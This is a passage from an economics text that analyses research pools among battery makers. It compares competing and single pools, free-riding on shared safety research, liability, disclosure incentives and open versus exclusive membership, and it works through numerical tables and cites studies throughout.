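The comparison changes when it includes the firms' research spending as well as the price of a battery. The next table again uses eight firms, no leakage and results that add up. It assumes that no one will pay more than $200 for a battery, which costs $100 to make before any research.

| | One pool | Two pools | Four pools | Separate research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a battery | $103.49 | $101.37 | $107.93 | $110.22 |
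| Research bill of the whole industry | 92 | 600 | 256 | 80 |
| Profit per firm | 134 | 77 | 100 | 116 |
| Profits plus consumer surplus | 5,730 | 5,479 | 5,042 | 4,958 |

Two pools give customers the lowest price and firms the lowest profit. Each pool spends heavily to get ahead, but since the other does the same, neither succeeds. The firms would earn more if they all worked alone. Compared with one pool, the price is about $2 lower, which is worth 206 to customers, but the industry spends 508 more on research.

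The number of firms at which two pools do better than one therefore depends on whether the measure is price or total surplus (profits plus consumer surplus). With γ = 100, two equal pools lead to lower prices than one pool when there are at least eight firms, but to higher total surplus only when there are at least 14. If spending adds up instead of results, two pools do better on both measures with eight firms and γ = 20, although the difference in total surplus is small (5,063 against 5,027).

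*Competing R&D Joint Ventures in Cournot oligopoly with spillovers* (Tesoriere, 2014) varies the number of competing R&D cartels and also finds that the results depend on how one measures welfare. A government that only wants cheap batteries has reason to prefer competing pools in more cases than one that also counts the firms' costs. Benefits to third parties, such as neighbours, could also justify research spending that looks wasteful in this table.

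### If members only share, or only set budgets

Both thresholds assume that members share their results and set budgets jointly. Tesoriere found that the effects of competing cartels also depend on whether cooperation brings synergies. The battery model shows a similar dependence when cooperation leads to more sharing of results. The table gives the research accessible to each firm when there are eight firms, γ = 20 and results are additive.

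| What members do | β | One pool | Two pools | Separate research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share results and set budgets jointly (RJV cartel) | 0.2 | 8.6 | 11.1 | 2.0 |
| | 0.8 | 8.6 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| Only share results (RJV) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Only set budgets jointly (R&D cartel) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| | 0.8 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

If members only share results, a single pool does badly for the same reason as the two-firm RJV, and each firm's research helps seven competitors instead of one. Two pools produce a larger amount of accessible research than one at every spillover level below 1, in any industry of four or more firms. When spillovers are high, separate firms do better still, because they learn most of each other's findings anyway and keep their remaining advantage.

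This pattern fits the findings of *Endogenous Formation of Competitive Research Sharing Joint Ventures* (Greenlee, 2005), which studied ventures whose partners share research but do not maximise joint profits. Greenlee found that such ventures improve welfare when spillovers are low, but that banning them is beneficial when spillovers are high. He also predicted that if ventures could limit their membership, at most three would form for much of the range of spillovers.

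If members only set budgets jointly, adding a member to a pool raises research when β is above 1/2 and lowers it when β is below 1/2, as in the two-firm example. The most research therefore comes from either one pool or none, never from two. Two competing pools can do better than both only when firms learn more from their partners than from outsiders.

Whether one pool is better than two depends partly on what the firms can legally and practically do together. If they can share findings but cannot agree on budgets, the strongest argument for a single pool no longer applies.

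### Pools of unequal size

Real pools rarely divide an industry into equal halves. Atallah cites a study by Combs of 27 cooperative research agreements, none of which included an entire industry, and gives several reasons. Firms may be following different technical paths, for example, or the more advanced ones may not want to admit the others. Some firms also stay out to free-ride on a pool's results.

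The example with unequal pools again has eight firms, full sharing within each pool and no leakage, but γ is now 40. This is because a pool of five and a pool of three could not both stay in the market at γ = 20.

| Pool sizes | Accessible research in the larger pool | Accessible research in the smaller pool | Average per firm | Total research by all firms | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 10.4 | $106.49 |
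| 5 and 3 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 10.2 | $106.05 |
| 6 and 2 | 8.2 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | $105.44 |
| 7 and 1 | 6.9 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 7.1 | $105.74 |
| 8 | 4.1 | None | 4.1 | 4.1 | $107.46 |

The price is lowest when six firms join the pool and two stay outside. A pool of that size can share most of the industry's findings and still has two firms to win as customers. If no firms stay outside, accessible research falls by a third.

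Heumesser uses a definition of concentration that helps compare this with Yi's work. One set of pools is more concentrated than another if you can get to it from the other by moving firms, one at a time, into pools at least as large as the ones they leave. For example, pools of six and five are more concentrated than two pools of five and a firm on its own. Each row of the table is more concentrated than the one above. Each step down the table lowers the industry's total research here, where there is no leakage, but would raise it in Yi and Shin's model, which has high spillovers. The average firm's accessible research still rises here until the pool has six members.

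The averages don't show how unevenly safety could be distributed. With pools of six and two, the two firms in the smaller pool would each have access to about one unit of research, compared with 5.2 if the pools were equal, but they would still sell about 14 per cent of all batteries. If the research makes batteries less likely to burn as well as cheaper, the uneven split protects most buyers better but leaves the smaller pool's customers much worse off. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the danger comes from the average battery or the worst one.

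Yi (1998), in *Endogenous Formation of Joint Ventures with Efficiency Gains*, found instead that an industry-wide venture is socially efficient. The results differ because of an assumption about research effort. Yi assumed that a joint venture's efficiency gains increase with its size, so a venture of eight automatically has lower costs than a venture of six, and complacency cannot occur. That is reasonable when the benefit of a pool is access to knowledge its members already have, but a larger pool can learn less if its members still have to make the discoveries.

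Yi also showed that members of a large venture may want to exclude other firms to keep those firms' costs high. In a 1999 working paper, Greenlee predicted that, under a wide range of conditions, an industry would divide into two or three unequal coalitions. Uneven pools may therefore be more likely than equal ones, even where equal pools would spread the findings more widely.

### When research wins few customers

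Two pools beat one only because each wants to take customers from the other, so their advantage shrinks as the products become less similar. Suppose again that an extra battery from a competitor lowers the price of a firm's own batteries by s dollars instead of one. With no leakage and results that add up, two equal pools beat one if

n > 12/s − 6

With identical products, s is 1 and the threshold is 6 firms. It rises to 18 when s = 0.5 and to 24 when s = 0.4. If spending adds up instead, the condition is n > 4/s − 2, so the threshold is 6 firms at s = 0.5 and 8 at s = 0.4. One pool is therefore likely to produce more accessible research in a small industry whose products serve different buyers.

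Rivalry between firms can also be so strong that a pool earns nothing from even a large lead over the other. This happens when firms sell identical batteries and compete only on price, because the pool's members then pass every shared saving on to customers.

Shared owners can weaken rivalry between pools as well. López and Vives (2016), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, show that when the same investors own parts of competing firms, the firms take each other's profits into account. They find that this raises research and output when spillovers are high enough. Below that level, an investor with shares in both battery pools would prefer that they not compete. Two nominally separate pools could then have much the same weak incentive to do research as a consolidated pool, while sharing results less widely.

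Two pools lose their advantage if research wins no customers from competitors, as when it only reduces a harm common to all firms. Suppose each unit of accessible research is worth a fixed amount v to every firm, whatever the others have. A pool of k members chooses x = kv/γ, so without leakage each member has k²v/γ units of accessible research. One pool then gives each firm four times as much accessible research as two pools, whatever the number of firms. If all findings leak between the two pools, one pool still gives twice as much.

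## Free-riding on research that everyone can use

Suppose one battery maker works out how to trace the cause of a fire and publishes the method. The other five can use it without leaving any less for the first, and the first cannot stop them. Economists call something with these two properties a public good. Each maker therefore has a reason to wait and let another maker pay for the research.

### What a binding budget achieves

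As before, suppose each unit of accessible research is worth v to every firm. A pool of k firms with a binding budget then has each member do kv/γ units, for a total of k²v/γ. The table illustrates this for six firms with v = γ = 1. All of them publish everything, so each can use the whole industry's research. A firm's net gain is the value of that research minus the cost of its own, γx²/2.

| | Research per firm | Total research | Net gain per firm |
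|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Two pools of three | 3 | 18 | 13.5 |
| One pool of six | 6 | 36 | 18 |

Rivalry between pools does not increase research here, because no firm's sales change. A pool of three chooses 3 units of research per member whether the other pool does 9 units or none. The only effect of splitting the industry is that each pool ignores the value of its research to the three firms in the other pool.

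A second pool can even lead the first to do less research. Suppose the value of another unit of research to each firm starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 for every unit the industry already has. Each extra unit from one pool then leads the other to cut its research by about 0.15 units. One pool produces 20.9 units, two pools produce 13.2 and separate firms produce 5.4. The gap between one pool and two is narrower than before, but it never closes.

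### When contributions are voluntary

Suppose a member of the consolidated pool quietly does 1 unit of research instead of 6. The industry's total falls from 36 to 31, which lowers the member's benefit by 5, but its research costs fall from 18 to 0.5. Its net gain rises from 18 to 30.5, while each partner's drops to 13. Every member has this incentive, whatever the others do. If nobody enforces the budget, they all do 1 unit and the total returns to 6, whether the firms belong to one pool, two pools or none.

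Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group will not voluntarily pay enough for a common benefit unless someone compels them or gives contributors a reward that others don't get. In the example, each firm counts only a sixth of what its research is worth to the industry. With 12 firms, each would count only a twelfth.

People in experiments often contribute to a shared good when they could free-ride. *Conditional cooperation in group contests* cites an overview that classes about 61 per cent of participants in public-goods experiments as conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do, and about 20 per cent as free-riders. Members of a research pool may therefore keep contributing if they can see each other contribute.

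Members also deal with each other year after year. If cheating makes the consolidated pool collapse for good, the cheat gains 12.5 in the first year and loses 12.5 in every later year. In a pool of three, if the other pool carries on, a cheat gains 2 and then loses 2 a year. The gain and the yearly loss are larger in the consolidated pool, but they grow in the same proportion, so either pool can survive if its members value a dollar of next year's profit at 50 cents or more today.

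This assumes that partners notice within a year when a member cuts its research. A cut to 1 unit lowers output by 14 per cent in the consolidated pool and by 22 per cent in a pool of three, so partners in the smaller pool are more likely to notice from the results alone.

Pools have several ways to enforce a budget:

- **Fixed dues.** Each of the six members pays 18 a year into a fund, which pays for all six research programmes. Dues secure the money, though not the quality of the engineers.
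- **Matching.** The fund adds five dollars for every dollar a member spends on research. The member then pays a sixth of its own costs and chooses 6 units voluntarily, for the same reason as in Katz's cost-sharing agreements. A pool of three needs to add only two dollars. But the fund still depends on compulsory dues, and members may relabel ordinary product work as safety research to collect the match.
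- **Audits.** A fine must outweigh the 12.5 that a member gains by cheating. If auditors catch one cheat in four, the fine has to be at least 50, nearly three times what a member gains from the pool in a year. In a pool of three, a fine of 8 is enough.
- **Expulsion.** This can backfire when the pool publishes everything. If the five remaining members do 5 units each and the expelled firm does 1, the expelled firm can use all 26 and its net gain is 25.5, more than the 18 it had as a member.

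Expulsion is a real threat only if the pool withholds its results. The expelled firm then has only its own unit of research, for a net gain of 0.5. But its customers also get less safe batteries, so pool members who want to prevent fires may be reluctant to carry out the threat.

Some evidence suggests that people will accept enforcement. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2006 experiment in which 84 participants could choose groups with or without the power to reward and punish fellow members. Almost all moved to groups with that power, where cooperation lasted and people earned more.

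### When the total is not a sum

So far, every firm's contribution has counted equally. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in other ways. If X is the amount available to everyone and xᵢ is what firm i contributes, the three main cases are:

sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

weakest link: X = the smallest xᵢ

best shot: X = the largest xᵢ

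Battery research could fit any of these. Each maker's records of past fires add to the common collection and improve it. If one bad fire would frighten buyers away from all home batteries, the industry's reputation depends on the least careful maker. And if several laboratories each develop a safer electrolyte that everyone may copy, the benefit depends only on the best one.

The next table applies each rule to the six firms. As before, each unit of X is worth 1 to every firm, and pools can bind their members.

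| How contributions combine | Separate firms | Two pools of three | One pool of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| Weakest link, equal firms | Up to 1 | Up to 1 | 1 |
| Weakest link, one firm with costs four times as high | Up to 0.25 | Up to 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Best shot | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Under the weakest-link rule, a firm that does less than the others lowers the result for everyone, including itself. A firm deciding on its own will therefore match the others up to 1 unit, which is also the best level for the six together. They can still get stuck at a lower level, because a firm that expects the others to do only 0.3 has no reason to do more. One pool can set the level at 1, but two pools or six separate firms could do the same by agreeing on a common minimum standard.

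A pool matters more if one firm finds safety work harder. If its costs were four times as high as the others', that firm would stop at 0.25 on its own, and anything the others did beyond that would be wasted. A joint pool would raise everyone to 0.67, with the other firms helping to pay the struggling firm's costs. If the five stronger firms formed a pool without helping the weak one, they would still achieve only 0.25. For this kind of safety, helping the weakest firm matters more than the number of pools.

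Under the best-shot rule, a consolidated pool funds a single laboratory to do 6 units, since a second laboratory would add nothing. Two pools would each prefer the other to do the work. The pool that does it produces 3 units and gains 4.5 after costs, while the pool that waits gains 9. If both wait, no research gets done, and if both go ahead without consulting each other, one wastes its money. The advantage of one pool depends on knowing which laboratory will succeed. When nobody knows this, a second attempt has some value as insurance.

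Hirshleifer found that the shortage of a public good is much less severe under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and more severe under the best-shot rule. He used the weakest-link rule to explain why people often behave unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules in experiments where players moved in turn.

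Many real cases probably lie in between. Economists call a good "weaker-link" when the smallest contribution matters most but the others also count. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that such goods allow agreements that benefit everyone and that members have reason to keep without outside enforcement.

### Does competition between groups reduce free-riding?

In theory, competition between pools adds nothing to research that is purely a public good. Experiments suggest that competition can still make members contribute more, at least if there is something to win.

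Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport (2001), in *Egalitarian vs. Proportional Profit Sharing Rules in Multi-Level Collective Action Problems*, had 48 students play 80 rounds in randomly changing groups of four. Each student received 50 tokens a round and could put any number of them into a group account. Every token in the account paid half a token to each of the four members, so contributing a token doubled its value for the group but left the giver half a token worse off. In two of the three conditions, pairs of groups also competed for 208 tokens, and a group's chance of winning equalled its share of the two groups' contributions.

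| Condition | Predicted contribution per student | What students contributed |
|---|---|---|
| No competition | 0 | About half their tokens at first, then falling towards zero |
| Prize split equally within the winning group | 6.5 | About 21 tokens on average by the last 20 rounds |
| Prize split in proportion to contributions | 45.5 | Typically about 45 tokens |

The differences are large, but each condition had only one session of 16 students. Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport note that each session strictly counts as a single independent observation, because the students kept changing groups.

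*Team competition and the public goods game* (Tan and Bolle, 2007) found that competition between groups raised cooperation in one-off games, even when winning earned no money. In repeated games, a cash prize for winning sustained cooperation. Groups cooperated more after losing and less after winning, so members of a pool that is comfortably ahead might contribute less.

More recent work supports the effect. In *Unity through rivalry*, Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen (2026) had pairs play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate. Some pairs competed against another pair in a tournament that paid the winners nothing. Decision Lab, Stringhi's research group, reports that first-round cooperation was 54.9 per cent with the tournament and 38.7 per cent without it. The effect grew as players gained experience. *Between-group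 competition enhances cooperation in public goods appropriation games* reports a similar benefit in an experiment with 276 students, where cooperating meant leaving a shared resource alone.

But these results may come from having a target to reach rather than from competition itself. Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, point out that a contest gives group members both. They ran four online studies with 2,828 people in groups of ten, comparing groups that had to beat a rival with groups that only had to pass a threshold. In the second study, people contributed 54 per cent of their money with no prize, 72 per cent when competing and 71 per cent when aiming for a randomly chosen threshold that involved no other group. Across all four studies, they found no significant difference between competition and thresholds, and their sample was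 large enough to have a good chance of detecting a gap of about five percentage points.

The same pattern appeared when the only reward was the title of "gold-star contributor". Competition, unlike thresholds, made people think less well of the other group. A joint pool could therefore try to get the benefit of a contest without creating a rival pool, by setting its members a target and rewarding them for reaching it.

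People may also hold back if their success hurts others. *Intragroup punishment and intergroup conflict aversion weaken intragroup cooperation* (Tan and Bolle, 2023) found that group members cooperated less when helping their partners caused losses to rivals, even when cooperating was efficient overall. This could be a problem in a contest where the losing pool pays for the winner's prize.

Members of a safety pool also compete with each other. In *The Role of Competition, Earned Money and Personal Characteristics in Climate Games*, Mokos, Vásárhelyi and colleagues (2024) studied groups of six that had to collect 9,000 units of money over ten rounds. If an ordinary group failed, its members lost half of their remaining money. If a group with internal competition failed, the two richest members kept 90 per cent, the middle two 50 per cent and the poorest two 10 per cent, which penalised those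 who had contributed most. Competitive groups reached the target less often, but the difference was not statistically significant with 12 groups in each of the four versions. Only 6 of the 144 players in competitive groups contributed nothing, although Mokos and colleagues calculate that contributing nothing was the best strategy. They also cite experiments by Milinski and others in which larger groups were less likely to succeed, which is a point in favour of smaller pools.

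### Who would offer a prize?

The battery example illustrates how large a prize might have to be. Suppose that two pools of three firms publish everything and cannot bind their members. An outside funder offers a prize, and each pool's chance of winning equals its share of the research. To raise each firm's research from 1 unit to the 3 it would do under a binding budget, the prize would have to be 216 if the winning pool's members split it equally, or about 43 if they split it by contribution. All 18 units of research would be worth only 108 to the six firms, so the prize under an equal split would cost more than the research is worth to them.

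A prize could be a government contract, lower insurance premiums or customers who prefer the safer brand. If the prize is customers, though, the research is rivalrous and the earlier comparison of pools applies. Publishing a method for tracing fires doesn't automatically bring any of these rewards. Someone would have to create a prize and judge who deserved it, which is harder for research than for tokens in an account. The experiments with symbolic prizes are encouraging, but they involved individuals playing for small sums, and a company might not change its research budget for a symbolic prize.

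### Harm to people outside the industry

A pool counts only its members' gains, even if it enforces its budget perfectly. Suppose each unit of research also prevents harm worth 12 to neighbours whose homes might burn. The best amount of research for everyone is then 18 units per firm, or 108 in total, but a consolidated pool still produces 36.

Liability changes this by making firms pay for the harm their products cause. The table shows a case where each maker's batteries cause a sixth of the harm.

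| Share of the outside harm that firms pay for | Separate firms | Two pools of three | One pool of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| Half | 12 | 36 | 72 |
| All | 18 | 54 | 108 |

Full liability and a consolidated pool together produce the best amount of research. Neither is enough alone, because liability makes each firm care about its own victims but not about its competitors' victims, who would benefit from the same research. Two pools with half liability do as much research as one pool with none. A government that can strengthen liability may therefore gain as much from doing so as from persuading competing pools to merge.

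Liability creates only limited demand for safety research. Victims may be unable to prove which product harmed them, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns and has insured. The larger the possible disaster, the more of the damage the company leaves out of its calculations. Taxes and safety rules can partly make up for this, since they can make companies act before anyone is hurt.

Economists have studied this problem mainly for pollution. In the model Poyago-Theotoky (2000) introduced in *Voluntary Approaches and the Organisation of Environmental Policy*, firms do research to reduce their emissions, and other firms can use some of what each one learns. The regulator cannot commit to an emissions tax rate in advance, so it sets the rate after seeing what the research has achieved. Without the tax, the firms would have no reason to do the research, whether they cooperated or not.

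Because of this timing, the regulator lowers the tax when one firm's research reduces emissions. The lower tax makes production cheaper for the other firm, but it also makes that firm's own research less valuable, because each unit of pollution it avoids saves less tax. Whether a joint budget increases research depends on which effect is larger.

A simplified example with two firms and no leakage shows the sizes involved. Each unit of output causes one unit of emissions, each unit of research removes one, and total emissions of E cause damage of dE²/2. The demand curve starts 100 above the cost of production, and x units of research cost γx²/2.

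| Damage (d) | Cost of research (γ) | Research per firm, separate budgets | Research per firm, joint budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 20.2 | 19.3 |

A joint budget helps when damage is small, as Poyago-Theotoky also found. The results for large damage are less settled. In the example, a joint budget raises research at large damage if research is expensive and lowers it if research is cheap, but the 2000 paper reports the opposite. The journal version, *The organization of R&D and environmental policy* (2007), received a corrigendum in 2010. *Environmental Research Joint Ventures and Time-Consistent Emission Tax* (Ouchida and Goto, 2014) finds that a joint budget among firms that share their results is socially efficient when damage is slight, or when damage is severe and research is very costly. At the higher damage level in the example,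 switching between separate and joint budgets changes the amount of research by less than 5 per cent, whereas removing the tax would eliminate the research.

Governments can also pay for research directly. In *Technology Policy in an Oligopoly with Spillovers and Pollution*, Petrakis and Poyago-Theotoky (1999) found that research cooperation often leads to lower welfare than research subsidies. They also found cases in which the best policy is to tax research rather than subsidize it. This can happen when research makes a polluting product cheaper, because firms then sell more of it.

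Once firms have to pay for harm, they may buy safety technology from specialists instead of developing it themselves. The specialists then compete to sell it, and so compete in their research too. Nimubona and Benchekroun (2014) studied companies that supply pollution-control technology and found that competition can produce more total research than cooperation when additional pollution does a lot of damage, even if the companies benefit quite a lot from each other's research. Strong liability could therefore favour one pool for the battery makers' shared research on fires and several competing pools among the companies that sell them fire protection.

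## What members disclose to each other and which firms join

A member that pays its full share can still cheat its partners by keeping its results to itself. In the earlier two-firm example of an RJV cartel, a battery maker that hides all its findings while using its partner's raises its profit from 1,157 to 1,506. Its partner's profit falls to 569. If the battery maker cut its research budget instead, its profit would rise only to 1,245.

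Partners would struggle to prove that a member had hidden anything, because a laboratory that reports nothing may have found nothing. A member can also keep its best engineers out of the pool, which would also be hard to check. Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington (1991), in *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures*, report that the founders of MCC, the Austin consortium, were at first reluctant to send their best researchers, perhaps because they feared that the researchers would reveal more than they learned.

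Companies can also limit what they reveal by choosing where to put their laboratories and which conferences their staff attend. Atallah cites a study of 70 agreements between European firms in 1980, in which information flowed both ways in only 29 per cent of cases and one way in 41 per cent. He also cites research showing that partners in Japan usually kept separate laboratories, and evidence that firms share less when a device is close to sale or competition is intense.

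### Paying the leader to disclose

Bhattacharya and colleagues looked for payments that would make disclosure worthwhile. In their model, firms first decide how much of their existing knowledge to reveal. They then choose how hard to work on an invention, without seeing each other's effort, and then compete on price. A firm can prove what it reveals, so it can't exaggerate, but it can conceal knowledge. All knowledge falls on a single scale in the model, so the leading firm learns nothing from the others and needs some other reward for disclosing.

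The leader, the firm that discloses most, never pays a licence fee and can collect one as its reward. If one lagging firm succeeds, it pays the leader part of the invention's value. If several succeed, the pool picks one at random to pay the leader the full value, and the others give up their right to use the invention. The licensed firm owes the fee only if it earns the invention's full value in the market. A price war would leave both firms with nothing, so the leader stays out of the market and collects the fee.

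Suppose one leader and one laggard are pursuing an invention worth 100. A firm with the leader's knowledge must spend 150P² for a chance P of success, and the laggard has no chance without that knowledge. The two firms do best jointly if they share the knowledge and each spends enough for a 25 per cent chance. A fee of 25, charged if the laggard succeeds, leads both to choose this plan.

| What the leader does | Chance that someone succeeds | Leader's expected profit | Combined expected profit |
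|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals its knowledge | 33% | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Discloses for a fee on success | 44% | 15.6 | 25.0 |
| Discloses for a fee on success and an entry fee | 44% | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The fee on success is too small to persuade the leader to share its knowledge, even though disclosure would increase combined profit by half. A higher fee could persuade it, but the laggard would then do too little research. An entry fee of 9.4, which the laggard pays before the race begins, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the laggard's later effort.

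Bhattacharya and colleagues show that an entry fee always works in their model if the leader can also limit how many firms enter the race. Without an entry fee, the fee on success is still enough when each of the N competing firms has at least a 1/N chance of success even with the lowest level of knowledge. Several laggards are then likely to succeed at once, which brings the leader the invention's full value. The fee on success fails when valuable knowledge is rare and few firms compete. It can also lead to too much disclosure, because the leader profits when several laggards succeed, even though a second success adds nothing for society.

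These fees depend on which firm disclosed the most, not on how much more it knew. Bhattacharya and colleagues avoided finer distinctions because a laggard might present the leader's knowledge as its own. Firms have better options if they can measure disclosure. In *Bargaining and Sharing Innovative Knowledge*, d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet study licence fees that vary with how much a leader discloses to a laggard. They find that a laggard that doesn't know what the leader knows can still obtain full disclosure without giving the leader any of the extra gain.

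A funder can instead make sharing a condition of its money. Atallah cites a study of Swedish firms by Fölster, who found that subsidies requiring firms to share results made cooperation more likely but weakened their incentive to do research. Subsidies that required only cooperation strengthened the incentive but did not make cooperation more likely. Fölster thought the weaker incentive under required sharing might reflect less duplicated work. Atallah suggests that firms might also have been colluding, or doing less research so that less would leak to competitors.

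### Sharing during a race

Firms often have to decide whether to share research before it is finished. *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development* (Erkal and Minehart, 2007), a working paper from the US Justice Department's economics group, describes a model of two firms that must complete several equally difficult steps before they can sell anything. Neither firm learns the other's results unless they are shared. Whenever one firm is ahead, it can share its completed steps with the other for a fee, and it does so if sharing raises their combined profit.

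In a two-step version, suppose each laboratory takes two years on average to complete a step, future profits lose value at 10 per cent a year, and a sole seller earns 100 a year. The table gives the two firms' combined value in two cases. In the first, research costs 5 a year and two sellers would earn 40 each. In the second, research costs 80 a year and they would earn 20 each.

| | Cheap research: share | Cheap research: keep secret | Costly research: share | Costly research: keep secret |
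|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader has finished one step, laggard none | 741 | 712 | 218 | 700 |
| Leader has finished both steps, laggard one | 800 | 825 | 400 | 367 |

When research is cheap, the firms share early in the project but not late. A leader that has finished both steps has the market to itself, so sharing would replace one profit of 100 a year with two of 40 and save only 5 a year in research. A leader that has finished only one step can't be sure of winning, and sharing puts two laboratories to work on the last step, so the product arrives sooner. Erkal and Minehart prove that if the laggard would never drop out, the incentive to share always declines as the project nears completion.

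When research is costly, a firm that is one step behind early on gives up unless the leader shares its results. The leader therefore keeps its early results secret to drive its competitor out. Once the lagging firm has only one step left, it would finish anyway, so the firms share results to avoid paying for the same work twice. A pool that discloses only late results may be withholding the early ones that would have kept weaker firms in the industry.

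Firms in this model are also more willing to share when the gap between them is small. They always share if they can collude in the product market, because the leader then has no competition to fear. A willingness to share everything is therefore not always a good sign for customers.

### When shared information replaces a firm's own work

Firms may withhold information even when sharing it would not lose them customers. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) studies firms that tell each other about weaknesses in their computer systems. Each firm spends less on security when it receives information from others, so its protection may go up or down.

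For example, suppose each of two firms wants 10 units of security work, and 60 per cent of a partner's work is useful to it. If both share, each does 6.25 units and gets the other 3.75 from its partner. If one firm stops sharing while its partner continues, the partner has to do all 10 units itself. The firm that stopped sharing gets 6 units from its partner and does only 4 itself, instead of 6.25. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn warn that, without suitable incentives, firms will break sharing agreements for this reason and the industry will underinvest in security.

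Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more to large firms and in industries with similar products. Whether sharing replaces a member's own safety work therefore depends on what members share. A list of known faults can save a member from looking for them, but a new test may make the member's own search more productive.

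### How many members a pool wants

Disclosure and membership affect each other because firms outside the pool are competitors that may learn what members share. Atallah models the two decisions together. A single pool forms, its members choose their research budgets and how much to share, and then all firms compete in the product market. A fraction k of what members share leaks to the outsiders.

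Suppose M firms are in the pool, N are outside, and each member does x units of research. Full sharing gives every member another (M − 1)x units and every outsider kMx. Each member's sales then change by

[(M − 1)(N + 1) − kMN]x/(M + N + 1)

Members gain from sharing if this is positive, which means that

k < (M − 1)(N + 1)/(MN)

In an industry of six battery makers, the members of a pool of two share everything if less than 62.5 per cent of it leaks to outsiders, and otherwise share nothing. For a pool of three, the threshold is 89 per cent. A pool of four shares everything no matter how much leaks, because more members benefit from sharing and fewer outsiders can gain from leaks. Atallah therefore thinks partial sharing must have other causes, such as the cost of explaining results or differences between the firms' technologies.

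Three effects determine how many members the pool has:

- The coordination effect favours a larger pool, because a joint budget then takes more firms' profits into account.
- The information effect also favours a larger pool, because a new member brings its findings and can use everyone else's.
- The competition effect discourages members from admitting another firm, because its costs fall and it takes some of their sales.

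A pool is stable if no member wants to leave, the others do not want to expel anyone, and no outsider who is willing to join would be accepted. Atallah's model lets members veto new ones, as MCC did. With ten identical firms, the pool that forms is usually smaller than the one that would be best for firms and customers together.

| Share of the pool's information that leaks | Members in the pool that forms | Best number for firms and customers | What limits the pool |
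|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 6 | 8 or 9 | Members refuse more firms |
| 0.4 | 6 | 9 | Members refuse more firms |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 7 | 9 | Members refuse more firms |
| 0.7 | 8 | 9 | Members refuse more firms |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 10 | 10 | Nothing; all firms join |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | Outsiders don't want to join |

As leakage rises, members at first become more willing to admit outsiders. If outsiders already get most of the pool's findings, members gain little by excluding them, and admitting them makes sharing safer. But when everything leaks, outsiders have no reason to join because they get all the findings anyway. The two remaining members then share nothing, and each earns less than an outsider.

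In Atallah's other version of the model, findings also leak from firms that have not shared them. Leakage from the pool still determines whether members share, but this general leakage leaves them less to tell each other. Both versions assume identical firms and only one pool, so they can't show whether the rejected firms would form a rival pool.

### Open and exclusive membership

A pool's admission rule can matter as much as how its members divide the costs. Under open membership, any firm that accepts the terms may join, while under exclusive membership the existing members decide who joins.

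To compare the two rules, suppose that eight battery makers can form pools, and that every member of a pool with k firms saves k dollars per battery. A battery costs $100 to make without a pool, and nobody will pay more than $200 for one. The savings depend only on the pool's size, so this example leaves out the danger that a large pool becomes complacent.

| Pool sizes | Profit per firm in the larger pool | Profit per firm in the smaller pool | Price of a battery |
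|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 134 | 134 | $107.56 |
| 5 and 3 | 152 | 107 | $107.33 |
| 6 and 2 | 160 | 75 | $106.67 |
| 7 and 1 | 158 | 43 | $105.56 |
| 8 | 144 | None | $104.00 |

If members can choose who joins, six firms form a pool and close it, because a seventh would reduce their profits. The other two have to form a weaker pool. If membership is open, one of the two joins the larger pool and raises its profit from 75 to 158, and the other follows rather than earn 43 alone. A single pool of all eight firms leads to the lowest price, but the original six members earn less than they did before.

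This agrees with *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies* (Bloch 1995), which found that firms that form associations to lower their costs end up in unequal and inefficient groups. Yi also found that open membership leads to an industry-wide venture, while exclusive membership usually doesn't. In the example, the two outsiders could pay the six members to let them in, because the outsiders would gain 138 together from a consolidated pool and the members would lose only 99. But Yi found that such payments do not generally remove the motive to keep firms out.

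Lin (2008), in *Equilibrium Research Joint Ventures*, models firms that decide one after another whether to join a pool. A single pool forms, and some firms stay outside unless research is cheap. The pool has more members than would maximise profit per member, but fewer than would be best for society. Lin's explanation is that sharing results makes competition fiercer once the research is done.

Open membership works less well if outsiders can use the findings without joining. In Yi's study of research coalitions with high spillovers, an industry-wide coalition rarely forms under either open or exclusive membership, but exclusive membership leads to more concentrated coalitions and more research. This may be because a small exclusive coalition can turn away a firm that wants to leave a larger one and do less research. Open membership can therefore attract firms that need a pool's secrets,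 but it does little to attract firms that can read its publications.

### Strong firms and weak partners

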